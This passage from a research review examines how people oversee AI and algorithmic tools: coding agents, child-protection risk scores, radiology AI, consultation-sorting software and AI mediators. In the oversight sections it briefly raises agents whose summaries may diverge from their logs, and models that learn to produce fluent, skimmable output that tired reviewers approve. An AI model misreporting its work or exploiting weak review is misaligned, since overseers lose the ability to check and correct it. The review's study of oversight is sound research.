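The judge ruled only that the remaining claims were plausible enough to continue. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that August, the two sides proposed a timetable, running until March 2027, for arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action. More than three years after the first report, the California court had not decided whether the reviews were lawful. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

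The speed of the denials is strong evidence that nobody weighed each patient's circumstances, but it doesn't show that the decisions were wrong. Cigna says the list identified claims that its plans did not cover. If that is true, the doctors' signatures added little. Doctors signing that quickly would have had trouble noticing any claims listed by mistake. The ruling matters for consultancies too, because a client whose contract says that a named partner will assess the recommendation may argue that signing it was not enough.

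### Job-centre clerks who rarely changed a profile

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based partly on an interview. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. The labour ministry presented the software as advisory and said clerks were free to change the result. Clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. Critics, including the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

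As with the police in Durham, the override rate alone does not prove that the clerks' review was cursory. There was no agreed right profile against which to measure accuracy, and nobody could tell from the records how someone would have fared with different help. Angelova and colleagues could make their comparison only because bail judges have one legal objective and receive similar defendants. The clerks' reported reasons are therefore more informative than the override rate, because none of those reasons concerns whether the profile suited the person.

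In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against Poland's scheme because a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, specified the data the scheme used. The government abandoned profiling in 2019. The ruling did not settle how much review a clerk should have given each profile.

### How developers oversee coding agents

The judges, doctors and clerks each reviewed one result at a time, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to produce a result. Software developers have the most experience supervising such agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all of them used coding agents several times a week.

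The developers rarely watched an agent work. Before it started, many wrote standing instructions, forbade certain actions, agreed on a plan with the agent and broke the job into small pieces. They then reviewed the finished code. Small tasks ended quickly, which probably made watching seem unnecessary. Correcting an agent halfway through did not work well, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again.

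Reviewing the code was hard because they had not written it. After asking for a correction, they also had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They coped by taking four shortcuts, each of which has a counterpart in consulting:

| Developers' shortcut | What it can miss | Equivalent for the clinic report |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as an account of what it did | Departures from the plan | Assuming the agent read every file it listed |
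| Treating passed tests as proof that the code works | Anything the tests don't cover | Assuming the travel times are right because the table adds up |
| Skimming the output and the agent's reasons | Subtle mistakes | Reading only the summary and headings |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Mistakes the reviewer cannot recognise | Accepting its reading of a building survey |

One developer felt more confident when two agents agreed, although agents can share the same mistake. Another released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. By contrast, a third read every line because colleagues would make decisions in meetings based on that developer's understanding of the code. The consultant is in a similar position when the board questions her.

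Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but their interviews cannot measure how many errors developers miss by using them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were relatively experienced users. Consultants may do worse with the same shortcuts because they cannot run a recommendation to see whether it fails, as developers can run code.

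Usage logs cover far more people but reveal less about their reasons. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's report on its coding agent Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, approving less in advance and stepping in when something looked wrong. The logs do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. They also do not rule out that people who trusted the agent from the start were more likely to become experienced users.

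### Why approving every step fails

Having the consultant approve everything her research agent does is probably not the safest arrangement. Suppose the agent takes 400 steps on the clinic project and four of them contain a serious mistake. At a minute each, the approvals would take her six hours and forty minutes. At five seconds each, she would finish in about half an hour but could read little more than the file names.

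If she has a 60% chance of catching each mistake, independently of the others, she has only a 13% chance of catching all four. If she also stops 5% of the correct steps, she interrupts the agent unnecessarily about 20 times. The 60% catch rate is optimistic, because 99% of the requests are harmless and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

More care would not solve the whole problem, because an agent asks permission only for things it is about to do. If it never opens the minutes that mention the bus service, the consultant has no request to refuse. The agent could also reach a poor recommendation through steps that all look reasonable, such as collecting the costs, calculating the journey times and building a scoring table, even though the table's weights determine which clinic closes.

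So she should approve fewer steps and choose those where her judgement matters. Before the agent starts, she could tell it which documents to read and work out with it which options to compare and whose interests to consider. The agent could pause after assembling the data, so that she can add what she knows about the doctor's post, and again before setting the weights. It should also need her approval before doing anything hard to undo, such as emailing clinic staff. Afterwards, she could compare part of the agent's log with its account of what it did.

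Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures, including reviewing a completed unit of work as a batch, requiring approval before consequential actions, and checking agents' summaries against their logs. They draw these measures from earlier research and have not tested them together. With fewer checkpoints, an early mistake can also spread further before anyone checks the work, so she would want a checkpoint soon after the data is assembled, while mistakes are still easy to correct.

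### Whether using AI weakens unaided skill

Even well-placed checkpoints depend on a reviewer who can still recognise bad work. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors there were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

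The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

This was an observational study without a comparison group of centres that never received the AI, so other changes could explain the fall. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 after, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. After the AI arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Lost skill might explain this too, but so might a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas.

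Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built over thousands of examinations. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to prompt them, a habit that might be easier to reverse. A convincing replication would randomly assign some centres to go without AI, follow the doctors for longer, and then withdraw the AI to see whether detection recovers.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing AI weakens the abilities oversight requires. They build on Bainbridge's point about lost practice and add a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train models. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, models may learn to produce more output like that, which makes careful review even rarer. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not measure it.

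Mitchell and colleagues also respond to three alternative views. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and its supervisor has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between agents and search engines is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt. The developers who split work into small pieces had already adapted, though they still relied on risky shortcuts.

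Others expect better explanations and tools to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that reading explanations also takes attention, which long sessions deplete, and that better displays don't shorten shifts. A third group expects oversight to become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such progress, and that training models on approvals from tired reviewers could reward the kinds of outputs that tire them.

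A reviewer's skills could decline while the final work still improves, if the AI gets better faster than she gets worse. That might be acceptable for routine calculations. It would be more worrying if the AI's remaining mistakes were ones only a practised reviewer could notice.

A firm could look for warning signs in its own logs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to score well. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards, but these recorded how many claims each doctor handled, which doesn't show how carefully the doctor reviewed them.

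The World Economic Forum commentary *The oversight paradox* suggests asking whether the reviewer could still do the job without the AI. This test makes sense for the consultant's travel-time model, but not for the contextual knowledge she gains from clinic visits.

### Juniors who no longer do the basic work

Juniors may never acquire the skills that experienced professionals can lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior developers tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those who could use an AI assistant for the tasks scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with about 67% for those who worked without one. The AI did not make the developers who had it significantly faster.

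In the law-student trial described earlier, by contrast, students who used AI to summarise the law did better in later work without it. The tasks may explain the difference. The students used AI to understand the material and then applied it themselves, while many of the developers could let the AI write the code they were supposed to be learning from. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, too, people who asked the AI for explanations tended to score better, although they chose to work that way and may have been keener to learn. Both experiments were short.

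Surgery has a longer record of juniors losing basic work, though because of remote-controlled robots, not AI. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, describes the change in *Shadow Learning* (2019). In operations without robots, senior surgeons needed trainees to help. With a robot, the senior surgeon could do nearly everything alone, so many trainees mostly watched. A minority became skilled anyway by specialising early, practising on simulators and operating with less supervision than the rules intended.

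Consultancies could end up in the same position, because a senior consultant with an agent can finish the clinic analysis without a junior. A junior might take two days to build the attendance table by hand, and the client has little reason to pay for that. The firm would have to treat the time as training and pay for it itself. It could also send the junior on the clinic visits, where they would learn to collect facts that the agent doesn't have.

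## Field and interview studies of contextual and ethical judgement

A consultant who gathers facts the agent lacks improves the report only if she uses them. Usage logs record whether a reviewer changed an output but rarely why, so some researchers have sat beside professionals and questioned them as they worked. One of the most closely studied workplaces is the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

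### The hotline and its score

When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, both have also seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for the family, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces from hundreds of items in county records. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate, and whether the county would remove the child from home within two years if it did. It marked the highest-risk families for "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors could override this.

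State law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool can influence only decisions about other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. In a review of the research, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that before the county adopted the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those risk categories come from the tool's scores, so the figures show that staff decisions differed from the scores, but not whether the decisions or the scores were right.

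### When the scores were wrong

For about the first year and a half, a software fault caused some database queries to return zero for families that had records. The tool therefore showed staff some wrong scores, although most were close to the correct ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared both versions with staff's decisions, a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately with real children.

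Staff often caught scores that were too low. Among families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators, who do not see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families that the tool wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all families it marked. At lower scores, there was little sign that they corrected overestimates at all. This may be because staff could open the county's records and find a history that the tool had missed, but had no missing record to find when a score was inflated.

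This is good evidence for giving reviewers the underlying files, but weaker evidence about contextual knowledge, because much of what staff needed was already in the county's database. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned to make decisions without a score, and ask whether later recruits would do as well. By 2021, only four of the nine call screeners other researchers interviewed were sure they had ever worked without the tool.

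A further difficulty is that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged staff mainly against the corrected score. Someone who ignored the tool and read the records would also tend to agree with that score, because it summarises the same records. Staff did investigate more of the highest-risk families after the tool arrived (71%, up from 58%). But they investigated these families about equally often whatever score the tool displayed, which is odd if the displayed score caused the rise. The tool's arrival may have made staff read records more carefully, or there may have been too few badly underestimated families to reveal a difference.

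### Whether staff narrowed the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every child scoring 15 or more. They reported that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under that rule, compared with 9 points in the decisions staff made. The county then sent them corrected data, and the table gives the investigation rates from their new analysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

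| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

When staff used the tool, the gap was less than half of what the automatic rule would have produced. But it was nearly the same as before they had the tool, so staff mostly avoided a disparity that following the tool would have added.

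The comparison with the automatic rule also probably overstates what staff achieved, because about 59% of these children would have been investigated under the rule, while staff investigated about 47%. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem with the bail judges by holding release rates equal. Under a stricter rule, with investigations only for the children marked as mandatory, about a quarter of the total, the gap would have been 11.7 points. That is still wider than the staff's gap, and the original analysis also found a wider gap under the rule at every cut-off tested, so the direction of the result seems sound.

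Observation suggests how staff did this. Many thought the tool gave too high a score to families with long histories of contact with public services, so they gave its scores for these families less weight. Such families in the county are more often Black. In one case the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody. The caseworker wanted to dismiss the report because investigating the home would achieve nothing. Several staff said they never considered race, while five caseworkers said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. Staff worked in one crowded room, where they overheard colleagues' difficult cases and offered their opinions.

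A smaller gap does not establish that the right children got help, since one group may have been at greater risk. The accuracy figures do not establish this either. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right more often than staff (51.0% to 46.5%), but with the corrected data, staff were right more often (50.4% to 48.4%). The researchers had counted an investigation as right if the county later removed the child or someone soon made another report. Only the county can remove a child, so its own decisions partly determine whether an investigation counts as right. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the analyses could not show whether the tool or the staff were more accurate.

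The county prefers to compare staff using the tool with staff without it, the relevant comparison for an agency deciding whether to adopt one. Its review cites *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) for the finding that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 points to 1.8. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, also found that access to the score reduced racial disproportion in investigations, though among low-risk children.

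Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, has less clear results. It reports that the gap in investigations narrowed by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. Other policies had also changed, and the pandemic began partway through the later period.

These findings are compatible. Staff using the tool may treat Black and white families more alike than staff or the tool would alone, particularly in the highest-risk cases, even though the overall gap hardly changed in the first two years.

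### Facts the score lacked

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing the nine call screeners and four supervisors. They saw staff use several kinds of contextual knowledge. A string of reports could raise a family's score, but a screener who had spoken to the callers might believe that two parents were reporting each other during a custody dispute. One family scored high, apparently because of the father's record, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another family scored low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting, information that was unavailable to the tool.

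Some staff followed the tool against their own judgement, partly because an internal team monitored how often they overrode mandatory investigations. Several believed they had sometimes exceeded an unspoken limit on overrides. Overriding the tool also meant writing an explanation, which staff found tedious and doubted anyone would use. When they reported possible flaws, they were often told why the score was right, so some stopped reporting them.

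They also knew little about how the tool worked, because the county had deliberately withheld details to stop them from manipulating it. They made guesses about it by betting on what a score would be or rerunning the tool with a relative left out. Many of their guesses were right, but some thought that every extra person in a family raised the score, when additional children lowered it. Reviewers with mistaken beliefs like this can make correct outputs wrong by adjusting for flaws the tool doesn't have.

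Kawakami and colleagues did not follow these families, so nobody knows how often the staff's explanations were true. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other out of spite, and one of them may still be neglecting the child. The bail judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used them badly.

Professionals can also cite missing context to justify a decision they had already reached. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones, but seldom changed a decision to match them. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on past data and lacked context. This objection is much more convincing if it names a fact that a colleague can check, such as the father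 being in jail.

In autumn 2026, the county's web page still described the tool as in use. Under the rules in the county's 2024 review, the software defaults to an investigation for scores of 18 to 20 if a child under 16 lives in the household, and to no investigation for scores of 1 to 12 if every child is at least seven. In both cases staff see a label instead of the score. Supervisors can change the default and regularly do, but accepting it takes less effort than changing it.

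### A routine for questioning the AI

Hotline staff improvised ways to test their tool, but Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, found a more settled testing practice in one of three radiology departments at a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to look for breast and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first impression and came without explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

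Experts reviewed the AI's output in all three departments, but only the lung-cancer radiologists consistently took its results into account in their final judgements. When the AI marked something they had not noticed, they went back to the scan, tried to work out what might have triggered the mark, and decided whether to change their own reading. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". Radiologists in the other two departments had no such routine and seldom used the AI's results in their reasoning.

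The routine helps because a radiologist who disagrees with the AI knows only that one of the two readings is wrong. Looking at the scan again can show which one, since a shadow that the AI marked may turn out to be a blood vessel or a small growth. This takes time, so a hospital that buys AI to speed up reading may take away the time its radiologists need to learn from the AI.

The study did not measure whether the lung-cancer radiologists became more accurate, so it cannot establish augmentation in the sense used here. The departments also differed in their tools, tasks and workloads. The lung-cancer tool may have been more useful, and the radiologists may have questioned it because doing so was worth the effort. Even so, a consultancy could copy the routine with little effort. Whenever the agent's finding about a clinic differed from what the consultant expected, she would open the source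 and write down what explains the difference before deciding which to accept.

### Discriminatory advice and company norms

Looking back at the evidence works less well when the reviewer has to notice unfairness. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

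The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. Those with the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, though their own biases still affected the result. Correcting the system therefore reduced bias more than having a professional check it. Online volunteers had behaved similarly in the earlier American hiring experiment, and since the professionals did too, the volunteers' inexperience probably wasn't the only cause.

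The JRC then interviewed some of the participants, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They had volunteered for the interviews, so their views may not be typical. But their answers suggest that recruiters may accept biased shortlists for a reason that training about automation bias would not address. A recruiter who believes the company wants people like its present staff may think such a shortlist is good.

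Allegheny's staff, by contrast, made decisions with smaller racial gaps than their tool alone would have produced. They could speak to callers, consult colleagues and draw on a professional view of what puts a child in danger, while the JRC's participants judged applications in an experiment. The two studies measured different things, so these differences in setting can only suggest why the results differ.

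### Why a value trade-off is not an error

Suppose a child-protection agency receives 1,000 hotline reports. With one cut-off score, it investigates 400 and misses ten children in serious danger. With a lower cut-off, it investigates 550 and misses six. The lower cut-off lets the agency find four more children, but it must investigate another 150 families, nearly all of whom pose no serious danger. Better data could correct these numbers but could not determine how many unnecessary investigations are justified to protect one child, so a reviewer's preference for the other cut-off doesn't show that the original choice was a mistake.

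Allegheny's staff disagreed with their tool partly for this reason. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted removal over two years. The county had chosen the longer period to add information that staff tended to overlook. A supervisor who dismisses a high-scoring report because there is no immediate danger may be judging the same facts with a different aim. In an override log, her decision looks the same as one that corrects a faulty score.

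Some ethical failures can still be reviewed as errors. If the law forbids sex discrimination, or the health authority has ruled out journeys of more than 45 minutes, a reviewer can check a recommendation against that rule. The reviewer therefore first needs stated criteria, including who set them and which ones the client is prepared to trade off against one another. Without such criteria, the JRC's participants fell back on what they thought their companies wanted. No list will cover everything, so the consultant must also be free to raise concerns it omits. For example, she might discover that the smallest clinic is the only one with an interpreter for a local refugee community.

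If she thinks the agent's scoring table settles a question the board should decide, she also needs the authority to withhold her signature until the board has considered it.

Finally, the reviewer needs protection when she refuses approval. Supervisors in Allegheny were formally allowed to override the tool, but some still followed it because they feared being accused of not using it. A consultancy could have someone outside the project appraise the reviewer, so that a partner anxious about the fee cannot punish her for a delay. It could also ask for written reasons for a sample of approvals as well as for refusals, which would make it less tempting to approve just to avoid explaining a refusal.

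Protecting consultants who refuse could also shelter one who does so out of habit or dislike of the client, so a colleague should examine her reasons. These three requirements follow from how reviewers failed in the studies, but the studies did not test them as remedies.

### What professionals say they keep from AI

The BCG interviews and chat records described earlier are some of the best evidence on which tasks consultants choose not to give to AI, and only a small minority kept the analysis for themselves. But advisers do not always have that choice. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed loan consultants at a bank where an AI system had taken over lending decisions and the consultants could not change them. The consultants had to work out what their expertise was now for. Asking such advisers which tasks they keep would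 reveal more about the bank's rules than about their judgement.

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals from many fields. Many wanted to hand over routine work and keep the tasks that defined their profession. In the general workforce sample, 65% said they mainly worked alongside AI, and 35% said they mainly had it do tasks for them. Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed a nearly even split, with 47% collaborative. This gap doesn't prove that anyone misreported, because the interviews and the records covered different people, and someone may rework an answer after leaving the chat. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells Claude.

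Comparing what the same people said and did gives better evidence on whether self-reports are accurate. One call screener in Allegheny told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched that screener switch from dismissing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, although the score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar mismatch in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools they used are now out of date, but better tools would not necessarily prevent developers from misjudging their own work.

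Surveys can show what professionals value or fear about AI, but not whether they act on those views. A consultant may sincerely say she never leaves ethical judgements to AI and still sign a report in which an AI agent set the weight given to patients' journeys. To find out, her firm would have to compare the weights in the agent's first draft with those in the final report, and ask her who decided on each one.

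## Evidence on stakeholder engagement

If a firm finds that an AI agent chose how much weight to give patients' journeys, it could have the consultant choose instead, but the patients would still have no say. Public bodies and researchers have tried several ways of hearing from the people a decision affects, and some of these methods now use AI.

### What engagement is for

An organisation may engage people to learn what they know, to settle a trade-off, or to make the result acceptable to them, and each purpose has different requirements. A receptionist who mentions the empty doctor's post has told the health authority something useful even if nobody else mentions it. Deciding how much extra travel for patients is acceptable to save money requires people with different interests, in fair proportions, and someone with the authority to act on their answer. People who lose out from a decision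 are more likely to accept it if they believe they had a fair hearing and could have changed the result.

Confusing these purposes can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the three clinics have 6,000, 4,000 and 1,500 patients, and one in ten writes in to oppose closing their own clinic. The authority receives 600, 400 and 150 objections, so closing the smallest clinic looks like the least opposed option. But the counts differ only because the clinics differ in size, which the authority already knew. The letters might still contain valuable facts, but someone would have to read them to find those facts.

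### How the Consult tool sorts responses

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a technical team inside government, built a tool called Consult to sort the written answers. Consult proposes a list of themes based on the available answers to a question. The policy team adds, edits or removes themes and approves the list. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes. Officials can correct these assignments, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

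The most detailed recent test is Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits and employment support. The evaluators measured agreement with the F1 score, which is twice the number of themes both sides chose, divided by the sum of the number each side chose. If Consult picks themes A and B and the reviewer picks A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The average was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Consult did about equally well on answers from disabled and non-disabled people.

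The result is less impressive than it looks because reviewers saw the themes Consult had ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with, rather than sorting the answers from scratch. Approving an answer without reading it would therefore have counted as perfect agreement. The median review took 19 seconds, which is long enough to read a few dozen words and far longer than Cigna's doctors appear to have spent, but leaves little time to consider what the tool missed.

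Comparing two reviewers does not solve this problem, because both started from Consult's themes. Reviewers in the main test left those themes unchanged for 73% of answers. If two reviewers each did this independently, both would leave the themes unchanged for 53% of answers, and they would match on the others only if they made identical changes. Reviewers would therefore tend to agree more with Consult than with each other, even if Consult were no better than an ordinary official. The two scores also come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes in between. A fairer test would have some officials sort the same answers without seeing the themes Consult assigned.

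Agreement was much weaker on answers that people submitted through a campaign website. When two reviewers checked the same answers, Consult's agreement with them was about 0.46 and 0.42, and their agreement with each other was about 0.48. In the next phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult's score rose to 0.86. Clearer themes could explain the increase, but so could reviewers making fewer changes.

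### What a count of themes loses

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, in which reviewers marked answers as "Other" 793 times and Consult did so only 47 times. Some reviewers had overlooked an existing theme, but others had found a reason that was missing from the list of themes. That reason was often in the longer list that Consult had produced before condensing it. Officials also split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into separate themes because they knew what the policy team had to decide.

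Makinson and colleagues stress that corrections barely changed the ranking of themes. On one question, though, Consult counted 318 answers for its top theme and 277 for the next, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. A minister who acts only on the public's main concern would have acted on a different theme depending on which counts they used.

In the benefits evaluation, reviewers found that 4.5% of answers (more than 3,000) fitted none of the themes. The evaluators reasonably concluded that the list had missed no common theme. But contextual knowledge often comes from one person. If a bus driver writes that the route to the next clinic stops in spring, Consult might correctly file the answer under "transport" with 300 others, but the authority would miss the fact unless someone read that answer. The authority would do better to have an AI search the answers for checkable facts missing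 from the agent's files, and then have a person follow them up.

The Scottish officials found checking and signing off the themes demanding, and said that each round was as difficult as the last. Afterwards they thought they should have trusted the original themes more. They valued the time Consult saved, which they could spend on what the answers implied for policy.

The latest Consult evaluation listed on Incubator for AI's *Insights* page, from September 2025, covers a smaller exercise on digital inclusion with 800 responses. The tool helped officials find the main themes faster, but they still had to read every response to write the report. This may change for major consultations. According to DSIT's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, officials on those will stop checking every response individually, though they will always review the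 themes and how the tool sorted the answers. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the team is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

AI can also help people before they respond. The University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) describes small groups of residents who discussed local climate policy, some of them with AI assistants that had information about the area. Council officers and a researcher rated the groups' proposals without knowing which group had produced which, and scored those made with AI about 37% higher on average. The groups still needed human facilitators, and the assistants sometimes risked interrupting the discussion and making people less confident. Better-written proposals are also not necessarily better informed about local life. In the clinic example, an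 assistant could explain the budget to a patient, but it wouldn't know about the bus unless the patient mentioned it.

### AI drafts of common ground

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI could draft a statement that people who disagree would all endorse. The study had 5,734 participants in the UK and called the AI the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

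In groups of about five, participants privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system used those predictions in a simulated election to select the leading statements. Participants ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system then drafted revised versions for them to rank.

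To compare the AI with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and offered them a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. But the human mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the AI revised their statements in this comparison, so the result does not show that AI is better than a trained facilitator who can talk to the group.

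The discussions also brought people's views closer together. Within groups, one side's lead over the other on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of experiments the share of groups in full agreement rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. But people did seem to converge when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from having a mediator write a shared statement, whether that mediator is a human or an AI.

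Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had about 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. This is encouraging, but it measures where a statement falls between two positions, not whether it includes the minority's most important point. The system also does not check facts, so if a group of patients wrongly believed that the bus was still running, it could draft a popular statement that depended on that bus.

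*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the main criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas did not want discussion to aim at consensus, so a system that maximises agreement may work against the free exchange he wanted. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to maximise, which data to train on and how to combine rankings already favours one idea of what discussion is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warn that technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. That answers part of Volpe's objection, but selecting statements for endorsement still does little to favour those that make a painful choice plain. Patients of all three clinics could endorse "good care close to home within the budget" and be no closer to deciding which clinic closes.

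Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that larger groups might get bland statements. They also leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the result matters to them. For example, patients have a reason to exaggerate if they expect their answers to affect which clinic closes. Some people may not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion with an AI facilitator, especially if they were sceptical of AI.

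### A field trial in Camden

From September 2025 to March 2026, Camden council in London tried related tools when it asked residents what they expected from adult social care. The think tank Demos led the trial. More than 1,200 people answered an online question. Camden then invited a representative panel of 50 to learn about the subject and discuss it, and 41 attended. After a further round open to everyone, 30 returned to agree a list of expectations.

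The software for the opening round could predict how residents would vote on answers they had not seen. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that the council did not use those predictions because it had unresolved technical questions for the supplier. The panel members cast their own votes, and each part of their list received 83% to 97% support. These figures are less impressive than they seem because many items, such as "Fair & Sustainable Funding", are easy to support when nobody has to say who should pay.

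Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports on some small groups that ran their own discussions, with software prompting anyone who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views, but there were long silences, and some people hardly spoke. Participants found it easier to relate to one another after they had met on video. A firm that replaces facilitators with software could therefore hear less from the quiet patients it most needs to hear from.

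In Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), officials credit the large turnout to community groups and active outreach, not technology alone. In the opening round, 59% of participants had never taken part in a council decision. The council still prefers meetings that are at least partly in person. Officials also noticed that residents said little about protecting vulnerable adults from abuse, which is a legal duty of the council. People cannot easily raise a problem they don't know about, so even a well-run panel needs experts and case records alongside it.

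### Letting affected people shape the rule

Lee and colleagues (2019) went further in *WeBuildAI* and had affected people help build the decision rule itself. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisation receives each donation of surplus food. Staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations disagreed on how to weigh need against distance. Each participant built a model of their own priorities. They either stated how much weight each factor should get or chose between pairs of possible recipients so that software could infer the weights.

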